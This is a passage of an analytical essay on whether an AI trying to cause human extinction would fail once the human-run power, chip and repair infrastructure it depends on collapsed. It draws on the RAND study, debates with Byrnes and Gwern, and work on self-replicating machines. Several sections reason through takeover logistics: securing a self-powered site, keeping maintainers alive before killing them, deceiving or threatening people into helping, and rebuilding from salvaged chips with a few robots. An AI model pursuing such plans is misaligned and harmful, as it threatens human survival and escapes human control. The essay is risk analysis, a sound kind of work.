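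*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, justifies a far higher failure rate of 30% a year on the grounds that Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. That average presumably leaves out the GPUs that never failed. A 30% rate would have produced about 30,000 failures over 100,000 GPU-years, around seven times the number in *SSH-Net*.

If a site loses a fraction *r* of its equipment each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Half is left when *t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*), which comes to about 13.5 years at 5% a year. The published rates give very different answers:

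| What the rate counts | Rate | Time until half are left |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs replaced on Delta (Cui and colleagues) | 0.4% to 0.8% a year | More than 80 years |
| GPUs with a first failure on Titan (*SSH-Net*) | About 4% a year | 17 years |
| GPU and memory interruptions at Meta (TrendForce) | About 9% a year | 7 years |
| Hardware failures at IBM (*ReviveMoE*) | 2% to 5% a month | 1 to 3 years |

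The 80-year figure is unreliable because the formula assumes that old equipment fails no more often than new equipment, whereas solder joints, capacitors and fans all wear out. Staff also looked after every one of these machines. Still, Heninger's five to seven years looks too short as a physical lifetime. A well-cooled stock of chips would probably remain useful for a decade or more, although the servers around them might not.

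### Making new chips

Chip production would stop as soon as the factories lost power, if not before. An AI with plenty of working chips might not need new ones for years, but when it did, it would have to restart an industry that had been idle the whole time.

A leading-edge chip begins as high-purity quartz. Refiners extract the silicon and purify it. Manufacturers then grow it into large crystals and slice them into thin wafers. A chip factory, or fab, builds billions of transistors on each wafer, layer by layer. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating and etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months, and a mistake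 at almost any of them can ruin it. Other machines then cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them with fast memory.

Very few companies can do the hardest parts of chipmaking. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Ajeya Cotra noted in her debate with Timothy B. Lee that even companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google, depend on TSMC to make them. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips use. Losing any of these firms would hold up production everywhere, because no other company could quickly take over its work.

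Even a working chip industry cannot always supply old parts. Oak Ridge would have needed new GPUs to replace all those in its Titan supercomputer, but according to Zimmer and colleagues, Nvidia had stopped making that model.

An AI could copy the designs and read the manuals, but it might still lack tacit knowledge, the skills workers have learned through practice and not written down. For example, a technician may know that one machine needs slightly different settings from the identical machine beside it. Lee thinks thousands of people in Taiwan have such knowledge, which is why the fabs in his thought experiment about vanished chip workers might take decades to restart.

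Cotra replied that companies would already have found it profitable to train AI on these skills, but Lee was not convinced. He suspected that fabs had already automated most of their routine work and still needed people mainly when a machine broke. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that fabs also depend on many thousands of components from other industries, where companies might have less reason to train an AI. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill most of those gaps. If she is right, the AI would already have much of the missing knowledge when people disappeared, unless it acted before this automation had happened.

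Cotra's other reply, that an AI could learn the work by trial and error, depends on how long its existing chips last. If each wafer takes three months, an AI making one at a time could complete only about 40 attempts in ten years. Engineers save time by testing a few steps at a time and running many wafers in parallel, and an AI could do the same, so a very capable AI with good robots might succeed within a decade. But it would need reliable power throughout, and it would have to make its own spare parts and chemicals, whereas the people in Lee's thought experiment could still buy them from every other industry.

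### The weakest link

A site with 100,000 chips that lost 4% of them a year, as Titan did, would still have about 50,000 after 17 years. But if the grid failed one day after people disappeared and the backup generators ran for nine more days, the site would lose power after only about 110 chips had failed. The other 99,890 would still be in working order but would have no electricity.

A site that needs several things at once survives only as long as the first of them to fail:

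*T* = min(*t*<sub>power</sub>, *t*<sub>cooling</sub>, *t*<sub>network</sub>, *t*<sub>servers</sub>, *t*<sub>chips</sub>)

In this example, *T* is ten days because that is when the power runs out. Doubling the lifespan of the chips would not change *T*, but tripling the generator fuel would add 18 days if the cooling kept working that long.

An AI with copies at many sites would survive as long as its longest-lasting site did. Most data centres could shut down within a week or two while one beside a dam, with a sealed cooling system, kept running for months. An AI that had time to plan could make sure it had a copy at such a site.

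Secure power alone would not make the AI self-sufficient, because its cooling or servers would probably fail next, after months or a few years. If the AI could repair those too, it might have a decade or more before it ran short of chips. But an AI that had made no preparations would have only days to restore its power, and would have to use machines it already controlled.

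## Whether the catastrophe would stop before killing everyone

Most imagined catastrophes would not kill everyone at once, so the AI supply chain would start to fail while many people were still alive. Deaths and panic would leave control rooms and repair depots unstaffed, the grid would break down, and the AI would lose the computers it was using to run the attack. On this view, an AI catastrophe is self-limiting because the attack would end before it had killed everyone.

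The argument is about ability, so it applies even to an AI that does not mind destroying itself. It works only if the collapse disables the AI before the last people die, and only if the AI would have had to act again to kill them. The timing is plausible, because the people who maintain AI mostly live in industrial societies, and the last survivors would probably live far from those societies. Whether the AI would have had to act again depends on the kind of harm it had already caused.

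### Superintelligence before self-sufficiency

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to catalogue the arguments about AI risk that guests made over eight years of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The self-limiting argument appears only once. The speaker argued that present and near-future AI cannot survive or reproduce without human infrastructure, and that people will probably build superintelligence before they build AI that can do without it. The speaker concluded that if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive, and added that exterminating the whole species is extremely hard, so a collapse caused by AI would not kill everyone.

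By comparison, 12 speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. These counts show how often guests made each argument, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge which arguments are sound.

The catalogue entry does not name its speaker, but the wording closely matches a June 2023 interview with George Hotz, an engineer who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, Fridman asks whether Hotz agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely kill everyone. Hotz at first says yes, though he blames the people who will use AI rather than the AI itself. A few minutes later he takes back part of this answer, saying he expects AI to kill "everything we call society today" but not the human species, because that would be "incredibly hard to do".

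Hotz's reason is that nobody has built a machine as robust as a bird, which can feed itself and reproduce in the wild. Fridman suggests that robots could go to a factory or a repair shop. Hotz replies that a robot that needs a repair shop is no longer robust, and that a robot with microchips cannot reproduce without a chip factory. Copying such a factory and its supply chain might take most of society. He says that robots, unlike living things, would stop reproducing if civilisation disappeared.

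This is a good argument against an AI lasting for centuries, but an AI could kill the remaining survivors without lasting that long or reproducing. It would need to keep enough machines running until it had finished, which might take months or years, and well-cooled chips could probably last a decade. An AI far less robust than a bird could still outlast a few scattered communities if it had secure power and some way of reaching them.

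### The RAND study

In May 2025 RAND published a longer study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. In Scientific American, Vermeer describes the team as a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who were sceptical about AI doom. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

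The team tried to disprove the hypothesis using nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to human existence.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of them, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland.

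The team was less sure about pandemics. Vermeer calls them a plausible extinction threat, but the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), is more cautious. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, so the AI would have to reach them by some other means.

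The paper concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles to find somewhere habitable. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The paper concluded that someone who deliberately released enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. It called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although its authors were unsure what part AI would play.

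From these cases the team drew up a list of four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. An AI would need the last one to reach survivors after society had begun to collapse. According to The Sociable, the authors expected that after enough deaths in the pandemic scenario, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

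The evidence for this requirement is strong for the pandemic, where the AI has to find the people the disease missed, but weak for the warming scenario. According to The Sociable, the report gives three minimum capabilities for that scenario: organising large-scale chemical production, concealing it, and having extinction as the objective. Operating without human maintainers is not among them, and it is hard to see why it would be, since gases already in the air would go on warming the planet whether or not the AI was still running.

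Even where follow-up attacks are necessary, the AI might not have to work without people for long. It could keep a few thousand maintainers alive while it killed everyone else, and then kill them too. This would be difficult, because the maintainers would need food, fuel and spare parts after the economy that produced them was gone, and they would have to go on helping an AI that had killed almost everyone they knew. But if it worked, the AI would have caused extinction while depending on people almost to the end.

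Critics of the study object that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods the team considered, and that people cannot predict what something much more capable would do. A defender might answer that any AI has a limited set of physical tools, so the critics should name another method. Neither side can settle this by argument alone. The team found that one method might well work and could not rule out another. If all three had failed, the study would be more reassuring, but it still would not prove that every method would fail.

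Robots could make follow-up attacks easier. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a software update could put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI. An AI could use them to act on the physical world, which the team thought would otherwise require human help. But the robots would need charging and repair, so unless they could maintain each other and their power supply, most would stop working soon after the grid failed.

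### How many people would survive

Very high death rates still leave many survivors when the starting population is over eight billion. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand could eventually revive the species. With 8.2 billion people to begin with, the arithmetic is:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
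| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

To leave fewer than a few thousand people, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in every two million.

If the 820,000 survivors were spread evenly through the population, a city of ten million would have about a thousand of them, and a town of ten thousand would have one. Many would be alone and would have to find others before they could farm together or raise children.

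But deaths would not be spread evenly. A disease might kill nearly everyone it infected but never reach a remote island, leaving a working community there with its families, boats and tools. Five thousand such islanders would have a better chance of survival than five thousand people scattered across a continent. The death rate among people exposed to a threat therefore matters less than whether anyone escapes exposure, which is why the RAND team worried about isolated communities.

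The team also noted that a hostile actor might combine several threats. A disease would not need to kill more than 99% of people if some other attack then reached the survivors. An AI that depended on people would have to plan the order of the attacks carefully, because the first could destroy the infrastructure it needed for the next. It could avoid this problem by launching them all at once, but then it would have to guess where the survivors would be.

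### Harms that continue without the AI

The self-limiting argument applies only to harms that need something to keep causing them. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about AI risk in general: a single consequential action could matter even if the system did not operate for long afterwards. Sorting the harms by what would happen if the AI suddenly stopped gives very different answers:

| Harm | What happens once the AI stops |
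|---|---|
| Attacks directed at particular communities | They end, apart from any already under way |
| A pandemic | It goes on spreading, but may miss isolated people |
| A nuclear war | Fallout and cold weather last for years and then fade |
| Extreme warming from long-lived gases | It continues for centuries or longer |
| The loss of food, power and medicine | It continues until survivors adapt or rebuild |

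An AI's dependence on people gives good protection against directed attacks. It gives some protection in a pandemic, since the AI could not pursue the people the disease had missed. It gives almost none against extreme warming, because the AI would do all its work beforehand, while the economy was running normally and people were maintaining the computers. To prevent it, people would have to notice the preparations and stop them. Vermeer recommends restricting chemicals that could cause such warming, reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

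The collapse that disables the AI would also kill people. A blackout long enough to shut down data centres would stop water pumps, refrigeration and most food deliveries, and many people in large cities would die without any further attack. People who grow their own food and draw their own water would suffer least. Infrastructure failure alone is therefore more likely to leave a small rural population than to kill everyone, though there could be far fewer survivors than after the first attack.

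### An AI that had already taken control

The RAND scenarios begin with an attack on a functioning society, and the AI then has to kill everyone before its infrastructure fails. Critics of the study argue that an AI could take control first. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they want to rule. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered after German bombing killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 9,000 of the Dutch population. If an AI similarly gained secure control, it could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, since it would not have to finish before the grid failed.

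An AI would also not need to survive without human maintainers to take control. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and that to do so they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list does not include repairing power stations, which people under an AI's control could keep doing.

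This reply is right that a slow extinction need not begin with a collapse. But an AI in control would still have to keep its human workers until machines could replace them. The critics have shown that an AI could have plenty of time to become independent, but not that it could kill everyone without becoming independent. They also assume that its control would be permanent, but the workers it needed could resist or sabotage the machines, and they would have more chances to do so the longer it depended on them.

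An AI that did become independent might then kill the last people without trying to. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop the transformation. They point out that people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, with oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, suitable temperatures and air pressure, low radiation, and air and water free of poisons. Machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. If an AI's industry kept changing the planet, it would probably eventually push at least one of these conditions beyond what people can survive.

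Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to an uninhabitable Earth is unlikely, but there are many. If a vast machine industry had a one-in-ten chance of ruining each of the seven conditions just listed, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>) of ruining at least one.

Heat is probably the simplest example. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If an AI's industry doubled that rate ten times, using nuclear power or another source that adds heat to the planet, it would release about 20,000 terawatts, or 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is about ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it would reach people even on remote islands.

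If this is right, an AI could cause extinction without wanting to and without tracking down isolated communities, which was the hardest part of RAND's pandemic scenario. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of those scenarios, but his list would wrongly rule out extinction caused by an AI that was indifferent to what its factories did to the air.

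The argument is weaker if the AI has any reason to keep the Earth habitable. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI's effect on the Earth to picking a planet at random, where people would probably not survive. But developers do not choose AI systems at random, and Critch and Krueger allow that enough care might preserve the conditions people need, though they do not estimate how much. The argument also applies only to an AI that outlives the collapse and builds a large industry. If the AI stopped working when the grid failed, the survivors would be left with a damaged planet, but no new factories would add to the damage.

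### Would the survivors recover?

Humanity could survive without rebuilding modern civilisation. People lived without industry for nearly all of the species' history, and before farming they probably never numbered more than a few million. Vermeer notes that past plagues were catastrophic but human societies carried on. A few thousand healthy people with seeds, tools and fertile land would have some advantages over their distant ancestors, including a rough idea of what causes disease.

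Survivors would also lack skills that their ancestors had. Fridman raised this objection with Hotz, saying that most people today do not know how to do most things. Hotz answered that some people do, and they would rebuild. He imagined a society somewhat like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology. If he is right, the population could recover without rebuilding the industry that had made the AI possible.

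How far survivors could rebuild depends on what the catastrophe leaves intact as well as on how many people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki write that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if one spared knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction and the other destroyed them. They add that a collapse lasting many generations could still be recoverable, and recovery need not reproduce today's institutions. A failure to rebuild within a century would therefore not prove that humanity never could.

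RAND researchers warn that even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. A volcanic winter that humanity could survive with a population of eight billion might kill everyone if only five thousand people were alive, all living in one valley.

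As a rough starting point for estimating this risk, Critch and Krueger put the chance that nature wipes out humanity at no more than about 1% per century. They use Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. Humanity has survived the past 100 centuries, so the formula gives (0 + 1) / (100 + 2). At that rate, the risk over a thousand years is about 10%. If a small population faced a risk of 5% per century instead, it would have about a 40% chance of dying out in that time. Nobody knows the true rate, but a population would spend much less time in danger if it grew to several million and spread across a continent within 300 years.

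### An illustrative calculation

These possibilities can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose that an AI has launched an attack intended to kill everyone. Let *a* be the probability that the first blow does so, including any lasting effects that need no further action. Let *s* be the probability that, if people survive the first blow, the AI keeps working long enough to pursue them, and *f* the probability that it then finishes. The probability of extinction is:

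*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *f*

The values below are invented and show only how the parts fit together. In each case, the AI has a 50% chance of finishing if it keeps working.

| Case | *a* | *s* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that needs an operator, dependent AI | 1% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Harm that needs an operator, self-sufficient AI | 1% | 95% | 48% |
| Harm that lasts by itself, dependent AI | 20% | 5% | 22% |
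| Harm that lasts by itself, self-sufficient AI | 20% | 95% | 58% |

The AI's dependence on people cuts the risk from 48% to 3.5% if the harm needs an operator, but only from 58% to 22% if the harm lasts by itself. In the second case, even making the AI completely unable to continue would lower the risk only to 20%, so making the first blow harder to prepare would be a better way to reduce it.

The formula leaves out the possibility that people survive the AI but die out later. If survivors had a 10% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction in the first case would rise from 3.5% to about 13%, and most of the risk would come from the aftermath rather than the AI. The formula also leaves out the possibility that an AI takes control without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki, who divide existential risk in a similar way, use a separate term for such outcomes.

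For a dependent AI, there is also a trade-off between *s* and *f*. If its first attack killed 99.99% of people, there would be few survivors to pursue, but almost nobody to run the power stations. An attack that killed 10% might leave the grid working, but more than seven billion people could fight back.

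## Whether an AI could rebuild from what people left behind

An AI that had just lost all its human workers would at first need only electricity for a few chips, some working robots, and enough time to build everything else, including a chip factory. It would also have the contents of every warehouse, workshop and data centre on Earth. This is probably the most serious objection to the dependence argument, because someone can accept nearly all the evidence about collapsing grids and complicated factories and deny only that the AI would need working grids and factories straight away.

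### Two robots and a solar panel

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, discussed scenarios in which a small team builds a superintelligence within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. In the comments, a reader supposed that such an AI existed but argued that it would still need at least a year to learn about the physical world by experiment, and would need people in the meantime.

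Byrnes replied that an AI could get what it needed from people by hiring, tricking or threatening them. If an attack on humanity then brought down the grid, Byrnes argued, the AI could rebuild as long as it had at least one solar-powered chip and one robot. The reader answered that robots, chips and solar panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The reader estimated that rebuilding would take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because the AI would have little computing power and few easily accessible resources.

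Byrnes then proposed a thought experiment in which every human dies at once, leaving an AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and operates two robots by remote control. The robots can start another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and panel, and they can assemble more robots from scrap for the AI to operate. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

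He could not think of anything. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he had seen reports of GPUs lasting for decades. An AI that could not replace its chips would also keep them free of dust and much cooler than their makers require. It could find usable GPUs in ordinary houses, and he thought there were hundreds of millions more in data centres. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. The robots could also be simple, since students have built one for about $20,000 that has no fingers but can vacuum and cook a meal when a person controls it remotely.

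The reader replied that the power stations would fail, leaving the AI without electricity within two weeks. Most of the grid would fail that soon, but Byrnes had put solar panels in the story so that the AI would not need it. He thought a resourceful electrical engineer could use car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels to get round the automatic shutdown of home solar systems.

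The reader had not realised that the AI was assumed to be off the grid. Given that assumption, the reader agreed that the AI could rebuild the supply chain from scratch, though slowly and with difficulty, and that a misaligned AI would therefore be an existential threat.

This was a real concession from someone who had defended the importance of supply chains at length. But the reader conceded only that the AI could rebuild if it started with everything in the story: two working robots, a chip powerful enough to run it, and a site with its own electricity. An AI with no robots could do nothing with a warehouse full of chips. The story also has no people left in it. If an attack left survivors nearby, a few of them with hammers could end the project by destroying the robots while there were still only two.

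How much an AI could salvage would also depend on how people died. A pandemic would leave the salvage intact, whereas a nuclear war would destroy much of it. In another discussion of the same idea, a commenter remarked that the AI in the *Terminator* films makes the mistake of starting a nuclear war before it has enough robots to rebuild.

### One working site

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made a similar argument in an earlier exchange, answering a commenter who called killing everyone "suicide" for an AI. Gwern objected that this assumed the AI would do nothing as the grid crashed. AIs that planned ahead could store energy, shut down unneeded parts of the grid in an orderly way, or run in a data centre with its own nuclear power station. An AI at such a site would not need the rest of the grid. It would need only one working place to start from, and people install more solar panels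 and automated machinery every day.

The commenter largely agreed, but thought the one place would need a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen robots about as capable as people. Even with control of any 10,000 existing robots, the commenter expected to struggle to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs.

Gwern asked why so many robots would all break beyond repair within a few years. The AI could put off making GPUs, perhaps for centuries, because it would inherit every chip people had made. Gwern put the half-life of semiconductors in use at several decades, and longer for unused chips, millions of which would still be in their packaging. Unlike Robinson Crusoe, the AI would not have to make most of what it needed.

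The argument is convincing about survival, because the AI needs only one site to work, and a planet with millions of buildings and solar panels probably has some good ones. It is less convincing about rebuilding industry, which would need many sites. Timothy B. Lee points out in Cotra and Lee's debate that if a process needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work the machines cannot. Without people, the AI would need robots there. Salvage would let it delay new mining, perhaps for a long time, but not forever.

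### Whether machines can build machines

Both arguments depend on robots making more robots. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, lists several reasons people have given for thinking this impossible. One is that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, so each generation would be worse than the last. Another is that a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

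Von Neumann showed that neither objection holds. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with an arm and a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throwing each back until it finds the one the tape calls for. It then finds the next part in the same way and joins the two. Once it has built a complete body, it copies its tape onto the blank tape in the new machine and switches the new machine on.

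Copying the tape prevents the endless regress. The tape describes only the body, and the machine can copy the tape without a description of it, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read. Von Neumann later formally proved that in a simplified world, a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states, one pattern can build another as complex as itself.

But as Freitas and Gilbreath point out, the sea freely provides exactly the parts the machine needs. If the parts are complex enough, reproduction becomes trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

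An AI living on salvage would be in something like von Neumann's sea of parts. If it found a warehouse of new robots that needed only charging, its position would be close to the case of the fuse. If it had only parked cars and kitchen appliances, its robots would have to cut, adapt and test nearly every part. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes robots, built from simple modules that fit together, that grow bigger, faster and more capable by absorbing pieces of other robots and of their surroundings. The paper argues that open-ended growth of this kind is possible only with a small set of such modules. Taking apart cars and kitchen appliances would not yield standard modules.

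### How quickly two robots could multiply

If a population of two robots doubled every six months, it would double 20 times in ten years and reach 2 × 2<sup>20</sup> robots, or about 2.1 million.

Whether the population grows at all depends on how many working robots each one builds before it fails. If that number is *R*, a starting population of *N*<sub>0</sub> becomes, after *k* generations,

*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub> × *R*<sup>*k*</sup>

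Robots that last six months and each build two others have an *R* of 2, which gives the 2.1 million. With an *R* of 0.9, even a thousand robots would dwindle to about 120 in ten years. The AI could raise *R* by building robots faster or by making them last longer, including through repairs. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could cope if they broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. That would be manageable if a typical repair took an hour, but not if each breakdown meant building a whole new robot.

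In the discussion that mentioned the *Terminator* films, another commenter suspected that robots made from scrap would be less reliable and less dexterous than the robots that made them, and that building them would wear out the originals. This is a practical version of the objection that von Neumann answered in theory. Suppose *R* starts at 2 but falls by 10% with each generation. The two original robots would have 28 descendants at work after three and a half years, but the population would then shrink, and the last robot would fail after about eight years.

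Such a decline is not inevitable. People have often made precise tools with less precise ones. Nineteenth-century machinists, for example, could make three almost perfectly flat plates by repeatedly comparing rough ones and scraping off the high spots. The robots also wouldn't have to make every part of their replacements, since people would have left behind enormous numbers of factory-made motors and bearings. An AI as clever as von Neumann would presumably notice that its robots were getting worse and change its methods, but it would have to do so within a few years, while it still had enough good robots to try something else.

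Bad luck would be most dangerous at the start, when there are few robots. If each robot builds new ones at twice the rate it permanently breaks down, and breakdowns are independent, the chance that the population dies out is (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the starting number of robots. That is 25% for two robots and about 0.1% for ten. But breakdowns would not be independent, because a fire or flood could destroy everything at one site. An AI with ten robots would be wise to split them between two sites as soon as it could.

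### Closure

A population of robots living on salvage is not self-sufficient, however fast it grows, and it eventually has to make its own parts. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. The NASA study was an early attempt to work out how much closure a real factory could achieve.

The study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. As Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the design, robots would pave the site with melted lunar soil and dig up more soil as raw material. One section of the factory would extract the useful elements, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply power. Each year the factory would make another 100 tons of its own machinery, and if all the machines helped build the next ones, it could produce about a million tons a year within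 a decade. Nobody has built it, and Freitas and Zachary call their figures crude estimates.

The study divides closure into three requirements. The system must be able to shape matter in every way needed to build itself, generate enough energy to do so, and direct every step, which is called information closure. The design needed about 272 billion bits to describe the factory, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. That figure leaves out any tacit knowledge.

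Making every part is harder than it sounds, because the factory also has to make the tools that make the parts. Suppose that a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, *m* kinds that are not yet on the list. Those new kinds need tools of their own, so the full list is

1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*<sup>2</sup> + *m*<sup>3</sup> + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *m*)

The list ends at 2,000 kinds of part if *m* is 0.5 and at 10,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. This is why Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, considers standard parts essential. Using the same bolt in every machine adds one item to the list, instead of the hundreds added by giving each machine its own.

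Full closure, in which machines make all of their own replacements, must be possible on some scale, because the world's machines, with people working them, already make all the world's machines. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Much of the disagreement about rebuilding is about this minimum size. If a few thousand robots were enough, an AI that began with two might build them within a decade, but if it needed a hundred million, it would have to rely on salvage for much longer.

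The last few per cent of closure are the most difficult. Earlier studies had concluded that space factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed. The remainder, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. Freitas and Zachary found a similar pattern for raw materials. The factory could reach 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. Reaching 100% would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements of American industry.

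Later designs have the same gap. Discover's *Robot Build Thyself* describes small desert robots that would scrape up dirt, bake iron, aluminium and silicon out of it, and shape these into machine parts and more solar panels. Such robots could make most of a new robot by weight, but turning silicon into a working chip is far harder than baking it out of dirt. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting a lunar industry with machines that cannot fully reproduce themselves and working up to an industry that can make all its own parts. Their modelling suggested that 12 tons of equipment, landed over about 20 years, could be enough. In a table of such a plan in Centauri Dreams (2017), each generation of machines takes about two years, chip-making begins within a decade, and the industry becomes almost fully autonomous in the sixth generation.

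An AI on an empty Earth would have some advantages over a lunar factory. Cars are already mostly refined steel, and electrical cable is nearly pure copper, so it would have little need to mine at first. The world's leftover chips would also give it a large supply of vitamin parts, which a factory with 95% closure cannot make itself. But it would have only those chips, while a lunar factory could keep ordering more from Earth.

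### How many robots the leftover chips could run

How many AIs those chips could run depends on how much computing power a human-level AI needs. Byrnes accepts that his story fails if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it, but he thinks this is unlikely. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could run an AI as clever as von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making such an AI more efficient.

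He reached this estimate by comparing the card with a brain. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If each signal is equivalent to about one simple calculation, the brain performs at most 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, and the card can perform about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

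Others expect human-level AI to need far more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second, which would take about 3,600 of these cards. Just holding a model with a trillion weights in memory would take a number in between, about 20 cards, because the model would fill about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, and each card has 24 gigabytes.

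Suppose that the AI can salvage 100 million such cards, that none of them fail, and that every robot needs its own copy of the AI. If two robots double every six months, they run out of cards at very different points:

| Cards needed per robot | Robots that 100 million cards could run | Time until the cards run out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 13 years |
| 20 | 5 million | 11 years |
| 3,600 | 28,000 | 7 years |

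In the first case, the AI would have a larger workforce than most countries before it needed a new chip. In the last, it would have to restart the chip industry with 28,000 robots, though Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of workers to sustain a modern industrial society. The AI might be able to run more robots by giving each one a simple autopilot and stepping in only for difficult decisions. One participant in the exchange with Gwern also expected AIs to keep improving their own software, so that the same chips could do more. Twelve doublings in efficiency would move the AI from the bottom row of the table to the top.

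One chip would also be much easier to power than thousands. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts at full load, and a typical rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a year, counting nights and clouds. The chip in Byrnes's story would need six or seven panels and some batteries, which two robots could probably set up. A group of 3,600 cards would need more than 20,000 panels, so the AI would have to start at a solar farm or a dam. Car batteries go bad within a year or two if nobody charges them, so the robots would have to collect them early or work only in daylight.

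Chips would fail during the rebuilding, which matters more the longer it takes. The reader who debated Byrnes estimated that it would take at least 300 years. If 4% of the chips failed each year, as on the Titan supercomputer, only about 480 of the 100 million would still work after 300 years. At 1% a year, nearly five million would. At that pace of rebuilding, the AI might well run out of chips before it could make any, even with as much solar power as it needed, so the reader could have conceded less.

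### Simpler ways to make chips

Byrnes expects rebuilding to be easier than the existing chip industry suggests, because companies designed that industry to make chips cheaply, and an AI would care more about simplicity. His main example is the electron-beam machine, which could replace ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It draws the pattern on a chip one spot at a time with a narrow beam of electrons. It can draw finer detail than ASML's machines, and Byrnes thinks it is vastly easier to build.

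Its disadvantage is speed. The time it takes to expose a layer is

*t* = *D* × *A* / *I*

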